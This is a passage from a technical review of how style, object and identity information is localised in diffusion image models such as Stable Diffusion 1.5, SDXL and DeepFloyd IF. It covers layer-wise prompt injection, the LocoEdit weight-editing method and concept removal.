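| 1.1 with 1.5 | images in the later stages, 1.1 million further steps | encoder, final resolution, target |

If objects start at layer 8 in every version 2 model and at layer 6 in both version 1 models, the looser filter, the resolution and the target are unlikely to have caused the difference. The encoder could have caused it, but so could the random starting weights or the original choice of training images, because all three changed together between versions 1 and 2.

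Isolating the encoder's effect would require training new U-Nets on the same images with the same settings, some with CLIP ViT-L/14 and others with OpenCLIP ViT-H/14. A third group could use the second-to-last layer of ViT-L/14, which would separate the effect of the encoder from the effect of the layer choice. Each group would need several random seeds to show how far the windows move by chance. Training full-size U-Nets this way is hardly practical, since Hugging Face's model card lists 200,000 A100 hours for the original model, so the experiment would have to use smaller U-Nets with the same sixteen-layer layout.

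Another experiment would take less compute: keep the U-Net of version 1.5 and retrain only its key and value matrices to take OpenCLIP's vectors as input. If the object window then moved from layer 6 to layer 8, the encoder would be the obvious cause. If it stayed at layer 6, the result would be ambiguous, because the rest of the network was trained with objects entering at that layer.

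## SDXL

Causal tracing revealed no single state to edit in SDXL's text encoders, so Basu and colleagues used LocoGen to search the model's 70 cross-attention layers. They found that a few layers starting at layer 45 control style and facts, while a few starting at layer 15 control objects. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a single group of layers controls both facts and objects.

### How wide the windows are

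With "a painting" in the layers from 45 onwards, SDXL no longer painted a house or a tree like Van Gogh, or a town like Monet. "Joe Biden" and "Prince Charles" overrode the two titles from the same starting layer, and "a dog" overrode Snoopy from layer 15. (The captions under these pictures name OpenJourney by mistake. That model has only sixteen layers.)

Basu and colleagues give different window sizes in different parts of their paper:

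| Attribute | Main text | Caption of the CLIP-Score plot | Appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Facts | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Objects | 5 | not given | 5 |

The appendix lists one value per model, so its 5 may be the largest of the three window sizes. In that case, only the value for facts would remain in doubt. The windows are narrow on any of these figures. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses a window of two layers out of sixteen, and the same proportion in SDXL would be about nine layers, but the search settled on three to five.

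The human raters found the effect less reliable than in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Of the 165 ratings for each model, 50 were 1 or 2 out of 5 for SDXL, compared with 29 for the older model. The number of top ratings was almost the same (52 and 54), so injection in SDXL tended to work completely or hardly at all. The summary vector that carries the original prompt past the cross-attention layers could explain some of the failures, but this is hard to check because the ratings for each model aren't split by attribute.

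### From layer numbers to named blocks

Other SDXL researchers usually refer to whole stacks of layers by their software names. Comparing their findings with LocoGen's requires finding the stack that each of LocoGen's numbered layers belongs to. Numbering in the software names starts at 0, so `down_blocks.2.attentions.1` is the second stack at the third level of the downward path. Later papers shorten this to `down.2.1`.

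| Stack | Layers in it | Numbers if the count starts at 1 | Numbers if the count starts at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `down_blocks.1` (two stacks) | 2 + 2 | 1–4 | 0–3 |
| `down_blocks.2.attentions.0` | 10 | 5–14 | 4–13 |
| `down_blocks.2.attentions.1` | 10 | 15–24 | 14–23 |
| `mid_block.attentions.0` | 10 | 25–34 | 24–33 |
| `up_blocks.0.attentions.0` | 10 | 35–44 | 34–43 |
| `up_blocks.0.attentions.1` | 10 | 45–54 | 44–53 |
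| `up_blocks.0.attentions.2` | 10 | 55–64 | 54–63 |
| `up_blocks.1` (three stacks) | 2 + 2 + 2 | 65–70 | 64–69 |

Layer 15 is in down.2.1 and layer 45 is in up.0.1, whether numbering starts at 0 or 1, and a window of five layers starting at either one stays within the same stack. This mapping assumes that the layers are numbered in the order they run, as they are in Basu and colleagues' lists for the smaller models. If the SDXL list put the middle block last, layer 45 would be in up.0.2.

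If the count starts at 1, both windows begin at the first layer of a stack. Layers 55 to 57, which control written words, begin the next stack. This pattern may reflect how the network works, since the first layer of a stack can influence the nine that follow it at the same resolution. It could also come from the search method, because 15 and 45 are multiples of five and a search that tried only every fifth layer could have returned them. The paper describes a search over every position, but the scores of the neighbouring windows would show which explanation is right.

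### One resolution for style and objects

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the coarse layers determined what a picture showed, while colour depended on both coarse and fine layers. That division cannot explain the SDXL result, because the windows for style and objects are both among the 60 layers, out of 70, that work at 32 × 32. The other ten work at 64 × 64.

Podell and colleagues trained SDXL to generate pictures of about 1024 × 1024 pixels, so each position in a 32 × 32 map covers a patch of 32 × 32 pixels. The layers that control Van Gogh's style in Stable Diffusion 1.5 have the same patch size, but each patch is a smaller share of SDXL's larger pictures.

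In SDXL, LocoGen's window for objects lies on the downward path, just before the middle block, and its window for style lies on the upward path, after that block. The LocoGen results include only the best window for each attribute, so a second group of layers could control objects almost as well.

### The same test, one stack at a time

There does seem to be a second group. In *Implicit Style-Content Separation using B-LoRA* (2024), Frenkel, Vinker and colleagues gave one prompt to a single ten-layer stack and another to the rest of the network, testing each of the six stacks in turn. They sampled 400 pairs of prompts, some naming objects ("A photo of a tiger") and others coloured objects ("A photo of a blue bunny"). They then measured how well the picture matched the single stack's prompt.

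Frenkel and colleagues found that down.2.1 and up.0.0, the first stack of the upward path, had the strongest effect on objects. Either stack could turn a bunny into a tiger. LocoGen also placed objects in down.2.1. The stack with the strongest effect on colour was up.0.1, where LocoGen placed style. Frenkel and colleagues used colour to stand for style because CLIP registers changes of colour more reliably.

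These results are good support for LocoGen because the two studies used different measures and windows. LocoGen changed three to five layers and checked whether an object or a painter's style disappeared, while Frenkel and colleagues changed ten and checked whether a new object or colour appeared. If each LocoGen window had fallen into one of the six stacks at random, both would have matched these results only about one time in eighteen (1/6 for style times 2/6 for objects).

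Their result also shows that the contrast between the two paths is too simple, because objects depend on one stack in each. The order of the stacks fits the result better, since both object stacks run before the style stack. The U-Net's skip connections may explain why there are two object stacks. They link the paths in mirror order, so the output of down.2.1 rejoins the image features just before up.0.0. A change in either stack therefore affects the picture at nearly the same point.

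However, the two object stacks, down.2.1 and up.0.0, can't each decide the object on their own. If they did, giving "tiger" to up.0.0 and "bunny" to everything else would produce a tiger, and giving "bunny" to down.2.1 and "tiger" to everything else would produce a bunny. In both runs, down.2.1 receives "bunny" and up.0.0 receives "tiger". The only difference in the second run is that more of the network receives "tiger", yet the tiger would disappear. The average scores must therefore include pairs, or directions within a pair, for which injection failed. The published example goes from bunny to tiger, and testing the reverse would be informative.

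The test also did not change the prompt in the five small stacks at 64 × 64. Because they kept the original prompt throughout, it does show that, unlike the fine layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4, these stacks cannot preserve the old colour once up.0.1 receives a new one.

### Training only two stacks

Frenkel and colleagues then used the stacks to take a picture apart. They trained SDXL to reproduce a single image using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and adds a product of two thin matrices to it:

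$$W = W_0 + BA .$$

They trained these additions in only two stacks, with the uninformative prompt "A [v]". The addition in up.0.0 captured the object and the one in up.0.1 captured its style, so a user could combine the object of one image with the style of another. An addition in down.2.1 also captured the object but lost more of its fine detail.

In the supplement, Frenkel and colleagues tried every pairing of eight groups of layers (the six stacks and the high-resolution layers at either end). Up.0.0 with up.0.1 gave the best images. Down.2.1 with up.0.1 also reproduced the image satisfactorily, but the style stack had to learn some of the object, so style and object were less separate.

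This is evidence of where new information can be added, not of where the original model stores information. According to the paper, training each stack alone does not separate style from content, so the separation comes partly from training the additions together.

### Images instead of words

In *InstantStyle*, Wang, Spinelli and colleagues (2024) found a similar pair of stacks using a reference image instead of a second prompt. They used IP-Adapter, an add-on that gives each cross-attention layer a second set of keys and values computed from an image. Stack up.0.1 transferred the image's colour, material and atmosphere, and down.2.1 transferred its structure and composition. When they fed the image only to up.0.1, they could use the adapter at full strength without copying most of the unwanted objects from the reference. Adding down.2.1 brought back some of those objects but helped when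 the layout was part of the style.

*InstantStyle* offers pictures as evidence, without scores. It also calls the two stacks the fourth and sixth of eleven, which doesn't fit the names it gives. The stacks named down.2.1 and up.0.1 are the fourth and seventh counting from 1, or the third and sixth counting from 0. The names are more trustworthy, and Frenkel and colleagues likewise describe *InstantStyle* as using the stack they had chosen for style.

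Wang and colleagues list the B-LoRA paper among their inspirations, so the two findings are not fully independent. Basu and colleagues cite neither paper, which makes their agreement with both stronger evidence.

### Later work on the same stacks

*One-Step is Enough* (2024) examined SDXL Turbo, a faster version of SDXL that can draw a picture in a single step. It trained sparse autoencoders on what each stack adds to the image features. The training data came from 1.5 million prompts. The paper covers only the four stacks with the greatest effect on the picture, which it gives as down.2.1, the middle block, up.0.0 and up.0.1. These include all three of the stacks that injection had picked out. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) sums up the roles that the autoencoders revealed, which appear in the last column here:

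| Stack | LocoGen | Frenkel and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Autoencoders on SDXL Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | objects | objects | layout | global composition |
| middle block | | | | low-level semantics |
| up.0.0 | | objects | | structural details |
| up.0.1 | style, facts | colour | style | colour and style |

The labels for down.2.1, composition and object, differ more than those for up.0.1. An object can change without changing the composition, as when a tiger sits exactly where a bunny sat. But a new object usually needs a new outline, and replacing Snoopy with an ordinary dog changes the proportions of the whole figure. The down.2.1 stack could set the large shapes of a picture, and with them the object, while up.0.0 fills in the object's structure.

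*ESSI* (2026), another study of SDXL Turbo, used autoencoder features to insert concepts into pictures and remove them. In a few preliminary trials, down.2.1 worked better for both purposes than the other stacks that had trained autoencoders. This is consistent with LocoGen's result for objects. It is only weak evidence about style, because the best stack for a mixed set of concepts may not be the best one for a painter's style.

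*ESSI* also reports that a style classifier trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 did far worse on pictures from SDXL Turbo, so the researchers had to train a new one. Comparisons between models therefore need care, because an automatic measure of style can change with the model even if the style does not.

The least comfortable result comes from *UnZipLoRA* (2024), which also splits one image into an object and a style. It criticises the B-LoRA division as too coarse, because training one stack for each often failed to recover the object's original appearance. *UnZipLoRA* therefore adds a second stack for the object and uses all three stacks of `up_blocks.1` for style. Those are the layers from 65 to 70, at 64 × 64, which no injection experiment on SDXL had linked to style. (The supplement also says that B-LoRA's style stack is in this group. In fact it is up.0.1.)

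Dividing the stacks this way raised similarity to the reference style from 0.216 to 0.265 on one measure and from 0.407 to 0.427 on another, while object similarity barely changed. But the method had previously trained only selected columns of each matrix, and in the chosen stacks it now trained all of them. The gain could come from training more weights, regardless of which stacks they are in. Training the same number of extra weights in other stacks would test this.

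Still, the fine layers may well contribute to style. They could add brushwork or grain that up.0.1 alone cannot reproduce, as they seem to in Stable Diffusion 1.4. But if they could not preserve a painter's style once up.0.1 stopped receiving the painter's name, LocoGen would miss their contribution.

### Why facts might sit with style

In LocoGen's test, a "fact" is a person's identity, and Basu and colleagues name only two examples, the American president and the British monarch. The question is therefore why the same layers in SDXL would control both a person's face and a painter's style.

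One plausible explanation is that pictures of different officeholders are nearly the same apart from the person. Prompts for presidents and monarchs both tend to produce a formal, centered head-and-shoulders portrait. Replacing one officeholder with another keeps that layout and changes the features, hair, skin and clothes. In SDXL, down.2.1 could set the layout and up.0.1 could determine the person's appearance. A character such as Snoopy differs from other dogs in his outline, which has to be right earlier.

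Frenkel and colleagues found that B-LoRA often captured an object's colour in the style stack, up.0.1, so a restyled object could lose its identity. To address this, they kept 40 to 50 percent of the original style addition. Part of what makes an object recognisable therefore lies in up.0.1, perhaps more so for faces.

LocoGen's different scoring rules for facts and objects are a less likely cause. They could lead to different layers even if SDXL processed people and objects the same way. But Frenkel and colleagues scored objects by their fit to the new prompt, as LocoGen does for facts, and still located objects in down.2.1 and up.0.0.

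The small number of facts is a more serious problem. With only two prompts, one strong result can determine the average. The president prompt is also a poor test in SDXL, which draws Trump, Obama or Biden depending on the starting noise. When the ordinary picture already shows Biden, injecting his name can't change who appears, and including such pictures reduces the measured differences between windows. Most of the result may therefore come from the British monarch prompt.

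A better test would use prompts that name people without mentioning an office. An experimenter could search the 70 layers again with several dozen pairs of prompts, such as "a portrait of Barack Obama" and "a portrait of Joe Biden". If the best window still starts near layer 45, the layers in that window control faces, and the link between an office and its holder has little effect on the window's location. If the window moves to down.2.1 or up.0.0, the result for prompts that mention an office needs a separate explanation.

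### Sending object and style words to different blocks

If objects and style depend on different stacks, a user might get better pictures by giving each stack only the words it needs. Sanjyal (2025), in *Local Prompt Adaptation for Style-Consistent Multi-Object Generation in Diffusion Models*, tried this on SDXL 1.0. The method aims at prompts such as "A cat on a flying car in vaporwave style", where SDXL may apply the style to only one of the two objects. A language parser splits the prompt $T$ into object words ("cat", "flying car") and style words ("vaporwave"). At each denoising step, a block then receives

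$$T' = \begin{cases} T_{\text{object}} & \text{on the downward path, before step } \tau \\ T_{\text{style}} & \text{in the middle block and on the upward path, from step } \tau \text{ on} \\ T & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The default $\tau$ is 35 out of 50 steps. The method needs no training, and it agrees with LocoGen in sending object words to the down path and style words to the up path. But it treats each path as a whole, so for the last 15 steps it does not send the object words to up.0.0, one of the two stacks that control objects.

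The reported improvements don't hold together:

| Test | Plain SDXL | With the method | Gain claimed in the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 prompts with styles, fit to the prompt | 0.3608 | 0.3692 | 0.09% |
| The same prompts, fit to the style | 0.2800 | 0.2881 | 0.08% |
| Public benchmark without styles, fit to the prompt | 0.3238 | 0.3238 | 0.41% |

The gains in the first two rows are 2.3 and 2.9 percent, far more than claimed in the abstract, and the last row shows no gain. Sanjyal also reports an ablation on the same 50 prompts, in which the best setting scores 0.3455 for the prompt and 0.2683 for the style. Both scores are lower than plain SDXL's in the main comparison, although this is supposed to be the same setting that beat plain SDXL there.

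The ablation gives no clear support for routing the object words, either. Its best setting is called "late only", and the settings whose names suggest fuller use of the method score slightly lower. The label "late" is also doubtful, because the chosen window runs from 300 to 650, presumably out of the 1,000 steps used in training, which is the middle of the process whether the steps are counted up or down.

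These experiments don't test whether the choice of blocks matters. The obvious control is to reverse the assignment, giving style words to the downward path and object words to the upward path at the same steps. A more precise test would use the located stacks, with object words in down.2.1 and up.0.0, style words in up.0.1 and the full prompt everywhere else.

Frenkel and colleagues tried something similar with their trained objects and styles. They compared five ways of distributing the prompt "A [c] in [s] style", where [c] is the object and [s] the style. Their example pictures came out best when up.0.0 received only "A [c]" and every other block received the whole prompt, and scenes with many elements benefited the most. Giving the other blocks only "A [s]" worked less well. Keeping style words out of an object stack seems to help, but the other blocks still benefit from the object's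 name.

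## Editing the weights of the located layers

Prompt injection leaves the model unchanged, so Van Gogh's style returns when every layer receives the original prompt again. Basu and colleagues' LocoEdit method makes a permanent change by rewriting the key and value matrices in the layers that LocoGen found. Given the prompt "A house in the style of Van Gogh", the edited model draws a house without his style. LocoEdit worked in the four models with CLIP text encoders (Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, OpenJourney and SDXL) but not in DeepFloyd IF.

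### The least-squares problem

LocoEdit needs $N$ pairs of original and target prompts, such as "A house in the style of Van Gogh" and "A house in the style of a painting". From each prompt it takes the text encoder's output vector for the last token of the subject ("Gogh" and "painting"). The vectors from the original prompts form the rows of a matrix $X_{\text{orig}}$, and those from the target prompts form the rows of $X_{\text{target}}$. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, both matrices are $N \times 768$.

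Let $\hat W$ be a layer's original key matrix and $W$ the edited one. LocoEdit chooses $W$ to minimise

$$\lVert X_{\text{orig}}W - X_{\text{target}}\hat W \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert W-\hat W\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is small if the new matrix turns "Gogh" into the key that the old matrix computed for "painting". The second term penalises changes to the weights. Writing $Y_{\text{target}} = X_{\text{target}}\hat W$ and setting the derivative to zero gives

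$$X_{\text{orig}}^T\,(X_{\text{orig}}W - Y_{\text{target}}) + \lambda\,(W-\hat W) = 0 ,$$

and solving for $W$ gives

$$W = \bigl(X_{\text{orig}}^TX_{\text{orig}}+\lambda I\bigr)^{-1}\bigl(X_{\text{orig}}^TY_{\text{target}}+\lambda\hat W\bigr).$$

The solution for the value matrix has the same form. Basu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01 for keys and values in every model because this gave the best edits. The method needs no images or training steps. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, it changes four matrices of 768 × 1,280 numbers, or 3.9 million weights, which is less than half a percent of the U-Net's weights.

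The paper defines $Y_{\text{orig}} = X_{\text{orig}}W$, but its solution uses $Y_{\text{target}}$, which it never defines. Substituting $Y_{\text{orig}}$ would give $W=\hat W$, so the edit would change nothing. $Y$ has to come from the target prompts and the original weights, as above.

An example with single numbers in place of the matrices shows what the formula does. Suppose the old input is 1, the target input is 0.2 and the original weight is 1. The original output for the target is then 0.2, and the new weight is

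$$w = \frac{1\cdot 0.2 + 0.01\cdot 1}{1^2+0.01} = \frac{0.21}{1.01} \approx 0.208 .$$

The old input now produces 0.208, almost what the target produced before the edit. With $\lambda = 1$, the new weight would be 0.6, and the output would move only halfway to that value.

The target input also gives a different output now, about 0.042 instead of 0.2, because a single weight serves every input. With 768 numbers per token, an edit can be more selective. For one pair of prompts with vectors $c_o$ (old) and $c_t$ (target), the output for any other token vector $u$ becomes

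$$uW = u\hat W + \frac{u\cdot c_o}{\lVert c_o\rVert^2+\lambda}\,(c_t-c_o)\hat W .$$

The edit affects other tokens in proportion to how similar their vectors are to that of "Gogh". A token with a perpendicular vector keeps its old output, while one whose vector overlaps by half receives about half the change. Nothing in the objective specifically preserves the output for "Monet" when an engineer removes Van Gogh.

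### How the edit relates to injection

Under injection, a located layer computes its keys and values from the target prompt with the original matrices. After a perfect edit, the same layer computes nearly the same key and value for "Gogh" from the original prompt. LocoEdit is therefore close to a permanent form of injection. If injecting "a painting" into two layers removes a style, an edit that has nearly the same effect on those layers should remove it too, so LocoEdit's success is less independent as evidence than it seems.

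LocoEdit only partly imitates injection, because it fits the new matrix to one token per prompt, the last token of the subject, while injection replaces all 77 token vectors. In CLIP, the tokens after "Gogh", including the padding, can also carry information about Van Gogh, and the edit affects them only to the extent that their vectors resemble the one it was fitted to. A successful edit therefore suggests that, in these models, changing how the matrices treat the last subject token and similar vectors is enough. Like successful injection, it does not show that the matrices stored the style.

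### Results in the four models

Basu and colleagues compared the CLIP-Scores of pictures from the edited and unedited models. The scores fell for style and objects and rose for facts, as intended. The style scores fell most in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and OpenJourney and less in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. The fact scores rose by about the same amount in all four models. Van Gogh's brushstrokes disappear from the sample pictures, and in some the patterns in the sky disappear too.

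The human ratings of injection followed the same pattern, possibly also because of SDXL's summary vector and the weaker effect of painters' names in Stable Diffusion 2.1. But raters judged only the pictures made by injection, so the evidence for the edits is limited to CLIP-Scores and examples.

Basu and colleagues compared LocoEdit with three older methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In 2023, Basu and colleagues had used one of these, DiffQuickFix, to edit the text encoder's first self-attention layer. Like LocoEdit, DiffQuickFix uses a closed-form solution, and it takes less than a second. The other two, Concept Ablation and concept erasure, fine-tune the model.

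| Attribute | LocoEdit's result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Style | comparable | all three methods |
| Objects | slightly worse | all three methods |
| Facts | better | DiffQuickFix only, as the other two do not edit facts |

Basu and colleagues say the result is weaker for objects because LocoEdit alters some of an object's characteristics instead of replacing it. They consider this enough to remove what makes the object a trademark. That may be right for Snoopy, whose distinctive features could disappear while a cartoon dog remains. But the CLIP-Score would also stay high if the picture still showed a recognisable Snoopy. Asking people to name the character would show which happened.

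### Effects on other prompts

An edit should not change unrelated pictures. To test this, Basu and colleagues combined 80 everyday objects from the MS-COCO image collection with four places (beach, forest, city and house). They measured how well the pictures for these 320 prompts matched the text, this time reporting CLIP-Scores on a scale where 30 means 0.30.

| Method | After a style edit | After an object edit |
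|---|---|---|
| No editing | 30.04 | 30.04 |
| DiffQuickFix | 29.61 | 29.32 |
| LocoEdit | 29.99 | 29.40 |

The style edit lowers the score by 0.05 points with LocoEdit and 0.43 with DiffQuickFix. The object edit lowers it by 0.64 and 0.72 respectively, so LocoEdit's advantage nearly disappears. An object edit is more likely to affect these prompts because all of them name objects and none names a painter. If removing Van Gogh also affects similar words, the damage should appear in prompts for Monet or Gauguin, which this test leaves out.

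Repeated edits are another problem. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, removed up to ten styles from newer image generators. When they used LocoEdit to remove the styles one after another, a combined score for removal and preservation dropped sharply. The results were better when they removed all the styles in one edit. The formula makes this easy, since prompts for all ten styles can go into the same matrix, but requests to remove a style may arrive months apart.

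### Localised editing against editing every layer

LocoEdit changes two to five cross-attention layers, but the same formula can be used to edit all of them. Basu and colleagues compared the two approaches and concluded that editing only the located layers is better. Their evidence is a set of example pictures for objects and facts, in which editing every layer sometimes produced the wrong result. They give no scores for this comparison and no examples for style.

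If the all-layer edit imitated injection perfectly in every layer, the model should draw the target prompt. The edit's failures therefore probably come from the ways it differs from injection, such as its focus on one token and its effect on similar words. The all-layer edit repeats these errors in sixteen layers instead of two.

On this reading, the pictures show that a small edit can do less harm than a large one, but not that the small edit has to be in the located layers, because Basu and colleagues do not compare it with an edit of the same number of layers elsewhere. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the comparison would mean editing each of the fifteen possible two-layer windows in turn. If the location matters, the windows that respond most to injection should also give the best edits.

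### Does localisation predict where editing works?

In language models, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found almost no connection between where a fact is located and which layer is best to edit. For *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, they used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer language model. They then edited each fact separately at each of nine layers with ROME, a method that changes one MLP layer. An edit might, for example, make the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. They measured success as the increase in the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase.

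The strength of a layer's tracing effect barely predicted how well edits worked there. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, where ROME is usually applied, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

Much of the 94.7 percent is probably due to the last layer, because ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every other layer tested. When an edit works at almost any layer, its success is not evidence of where the fact was stored. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that several other layers contribute.

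They also list what a successful edit at a located layer leaves open:

- whether edits work better where localisation is stronger
- whether the behaviour can change only through an edit at that layer
- whether another layer would have been a better choice

The LocoEdit results leave the same gaps, and they include an example of the second. DiffQuickFix, which edits the text encoder, removes styles from Stable Diffusion 1.5 about as well as LocoEdit does. Since editing either part of the model works, a successful edit doesn't show that the style is stored only in the part that was edited.

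Still, there is good reason to expect a closer connection between localization and editing in LocoEdit than in GPT-J. LocoGen and LocoEdit both make a layer respond to one prompt as if it had received another, whereas Hase and colleagues compared causal tracing with an edit that inserts a false answer. They also tested an edit designed to resemble tracing, which trained the model to give the right answer to a noisy input. The connection was stronger for this edit but still weak, and tracing explained only about 3 percent more of the variation in editing success.

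### Tests in image models

In the most direct test so far, the bias experiment in Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuning the layers ranked highest by injection worked slightly better than fine-tuning random layers. But the experiment used different attributes and a different kind of edit from LocoEdit.

In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) tested fine-tuning on PixArt-α, a model with 28 transformer blocks instead of a U-Net. They located the blocks in which a painter's name contributed most to the image features, then removed the styles of 30 artists by fine-tuning only five blocks. This removed the styles about as well as fine-tuning the whole model and better preserved other styles and image quality. It was also 15 to 20 percent faster and used about 30 percent less memory.

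This comparison has the same weakness as LocoEdit's, because the localised version differs from the full one in both the number and the choice of blocks. Another result in the paper suggests that the edit does not have to cover every block that contributes to a style. Injecting a neutral prompt into four blocks was enough to hide about 80 percent of the artists' styles, but Van Gogh's required around twelve. If his style was among the 30 that fine-tuning removed, changing five blocks overrode the contribution of the other seven or so, much as ROME seems to do in language models.

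Kumar and colleagues compared LocoEdit with UCE (Unified Concept Editing), which edits cross-attention matrices throughout the network. They used Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux and two sizes of Infinity, a generator that builds up an image at successively finer scales. A vision-language model judged whether each picture showed the style or object the edit was meant to remove. The table gives the percentage of pictures judged not to show it. The "no edit" columns are calculated from how often the same judge recognised the requested style or object in the original models' pictures.

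| Model | Style, no edit | Style, LocoEdit | Style, UCE | Object, no edit | Object, LocoEdit | Object, UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 37.9 | 41.5 | 61.8 | 5.7 | 37.9 | 84.5 |
| Flux | 68.2 | 66.5 | 67.4 | 4.7 | 35.8 | 87.5 |
| Infinity-2B | 61.2 | 81.3 | 68.6 | 4.4 | 85.7 | 72.5 |
| Infinity-8B | 36.8 | 80.1 | 76.8 | 3.6 | 88.7 | 75.4 |

In Flux, neither method had a measurable effect on style. LocoEdit scored 66.5 percent, compared with about 68 percent for the unedited model (the "no edit" column), which already fails to show the requested style in that share of cases. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, LocoEdit's gain over the unedited model is less than four points.

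LocoEdit removed more than UCE in both versions of Infinity, but much less in Stable Diffusion 3.5, and it removed fewer objects in Flux. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux change the text vectors from layer to layer, so Kumar and colleagues had to replace LocoGen's search and locate layers by setting activations to zero. The weak edits in these two models could be evidence that localisation matters, because the layers may have been poorly chosen. They could also result from the changing text vectors themselves, because the editing formula assumes fixed vectors.

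LocoEdit and UCE differ in their objectives as well as in the layers they edit. *Empty SPACE* (2026) explains that the UCE objective has additional terms that preserve other concepts, which LocoEdit lacks. This may be why style removal in Infinity did more harm with LocoEdit. The judge recognised the right object in 62 to 63 percent of the pictures after LocoEdit, compared with 69 to 74 percent after UCE and about 96 percent without an edit. A fair test of location would use the same objective and vary only the layers.

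### Switching off single neurons

Basu and colleagues also tested whether switching off a few neurons, rather than editing a whole layer, would remove a painter's style. "Neurons" is their term for the 1,280 numbers in each key or value vector of the controlling layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

To find the neurons for a painter, the keys and values of the last subject token are computed for two sets of prompts, one with the painter's name and one without. Each neuron then gets a z-score, which measures the difference in its average activation between the two sets, relative to its normal variation. The neurons with the largest absolute z-scores are set to zero during generation.

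Switching off 50 neurons weakened the style, and switching off 100 weakened it more but reduced image quality. Basu and colleagues suggest that the same neurons also carry information about other visual attributes, which is likely given how the method works. LocoEdit changes a layer's response to vectors that resemble "Gogh", whereas switching off a neuron removes one number from the layer's response to every word, including "house" and "sky". Switching off 100 neurons removes almost 8 percent of the numbers in each key or value vector.

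They conclude from this result that knowledge of a style can be localised to a few neurons, but two parts of the experiment make this uncertain. First, damage to the picture could also lower the CLIP-Score against "style of Van Gogh", and they report no comparison with 50 or 100 randomly chosen neurons. Second, for each of six artists, they selected the neurons using 57 prompts with the artist's name inserted, then tested the effect on 8 to 11 of the same prompts. Testing on new prompts would show whether the neurons respond to the style in general.

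Research on memorised training images gives another reason for caution. *Finding NeMo* (2024) switched off individual neurons in cross-attention value layers to stop a model from copying such images. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024) reports that different sets of memorised prompts led to largely the same neurons in Stable Diffusion 1.5. But Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding DoRI* that Stable Diffusion 1.4 could still reproduce memorised images after such pruning, and that different methods selected different weights for the same image. This result may not carry over to styles, which are much broader than a single picture, but it shows that switching off neurons can stop the usual prompt from reproducing an image without removing the image from the model.

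## DeepFloyd IF and its T5 text encoder

Using LocoGen, Basu and colleagues found one window of layers for each attribute in the four models with CLIP text encoders. In DeepFloyd IF, the window changed with the prompt, and when they edited the located layers with LocoEdit, the model produced meaningless pictures. They attribute the failed edits to the T5 text encoder, but later research on T5 supports only part of that explanation.

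### Three stages in pixels

DeepFloyd IF combines one text encoder with three diffusion networks. The first network turns the prompt into a 64 × 64 image, the second enlarges it to 256 × 256, and the third to 1024 × 1024. Stability AI trained the first network in three sizes, with 400 million, 900 million and 4.3 billion parameters.

Basu and colleagues do not specify which of DeepFloyd IF's networks they tested, but it was almost certainly the first. Their appendix lists 22 cross-attention layers, the same number that Staniszewski and colleagues give for DeepFloyd IF. Staniszewski and colleagues' figures imply a total of about 4.2 billion parameters, which fits the largest version of the first network. The smaller versions may also have 22 layers, so the size that Basu and colleagues used remains uncertain.

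They also do not report which prompt the enlarging networks received, which matters because the second network also reads a prompt. Each pixel of the first image becomes 16 pixels after the second stage and 256 after the third, so the later networks have to add much of a painter's brushwork and most of the detail in a face.

If the second network received "a house in the style of Van Gogh", it could add back the brushstrokes that injection had removed. If it received "a painting" instead, all its layers would have helped to remove the style, not just the three under test. Judging the 64 × 64 images, or giving the later networks an empty prompt, would avoid the problem.

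Sources describe the third stage differently. According to the developers' project page, Stability AI's *DeepFloyd-IF (Imagen Free)*, all three stages use T5. Hugging Face's *IF* mentions T5 only for the first two and identifies the third as Stability AI's separate upscaler. That upscaler has its own CLIP text encoder, so a prompt could also affect the final enlargement.

### Text and image in one attention layer

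A cross-attention layer in Stable Diffusion computes its keys and values from the prompt alone. In DeepFloyd IF, as Staniszewski and colleagues explain, it also computes keys and values from the image features $h$ and joins the two sets:

$$K = \bigl[\,cW^K_{\text{text}};\ hW^K_{\text{image}}\,\bigr], \qquad V = \bigl[\,cW^V_{\text{text}};\ hW^V_{\text{image}}\,\bigr].$$

Each image position can therefore draw on the words and the rest of the picture in the same step. The weights on all the text and image keys together add up to 1. The prompt supplies 77 keys at every resolution, while the image supplies 64 at 8 × 8, 256 at 16 × 16 and 1,024 at 32 × 32. If every key matched equally well, the text would get 55 percent of the weight at 8 × 8, 23 percent at 16 × 16 and 7 percent at 32 × 32.

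In practice, some keys match a query better than others, and training can offset the difference in the number of keys. Still, a position in DeepFloyd IF can give the prompt almost no attention weight, while a position in Stable Diffusion must divide all its weight among the prompt's tokens.

Prompt injection directly changes only the keys and values computed from the text, not those computed from the image. Hugging Face also lists attention pooling among the network's components. It condenses the text vectors into a single vector, which reaches the network outside the cross-attention layers, like the summary vector in SDXL. This vector presumably still comes from the original prompt, giving that prompt another route into the network.

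### Four prompts and three starting layers

Basu and colleagues used a window of three layers for DeepFloyd IF and reported a starting layer for each of four kinds of prompt. The table gives the position of each window, counting layers from 1 in the order they run.

| Original prompt | Injected prompt | Reported start | Window if the count starts at 1 | Window if the count starts at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
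| The British Monarch | Prince Charles | 6 | 6–8: downward path, last layer at 16 × 16 and first two at 8 × 8 | 7–9: downward path, all three at 8 × 8 |
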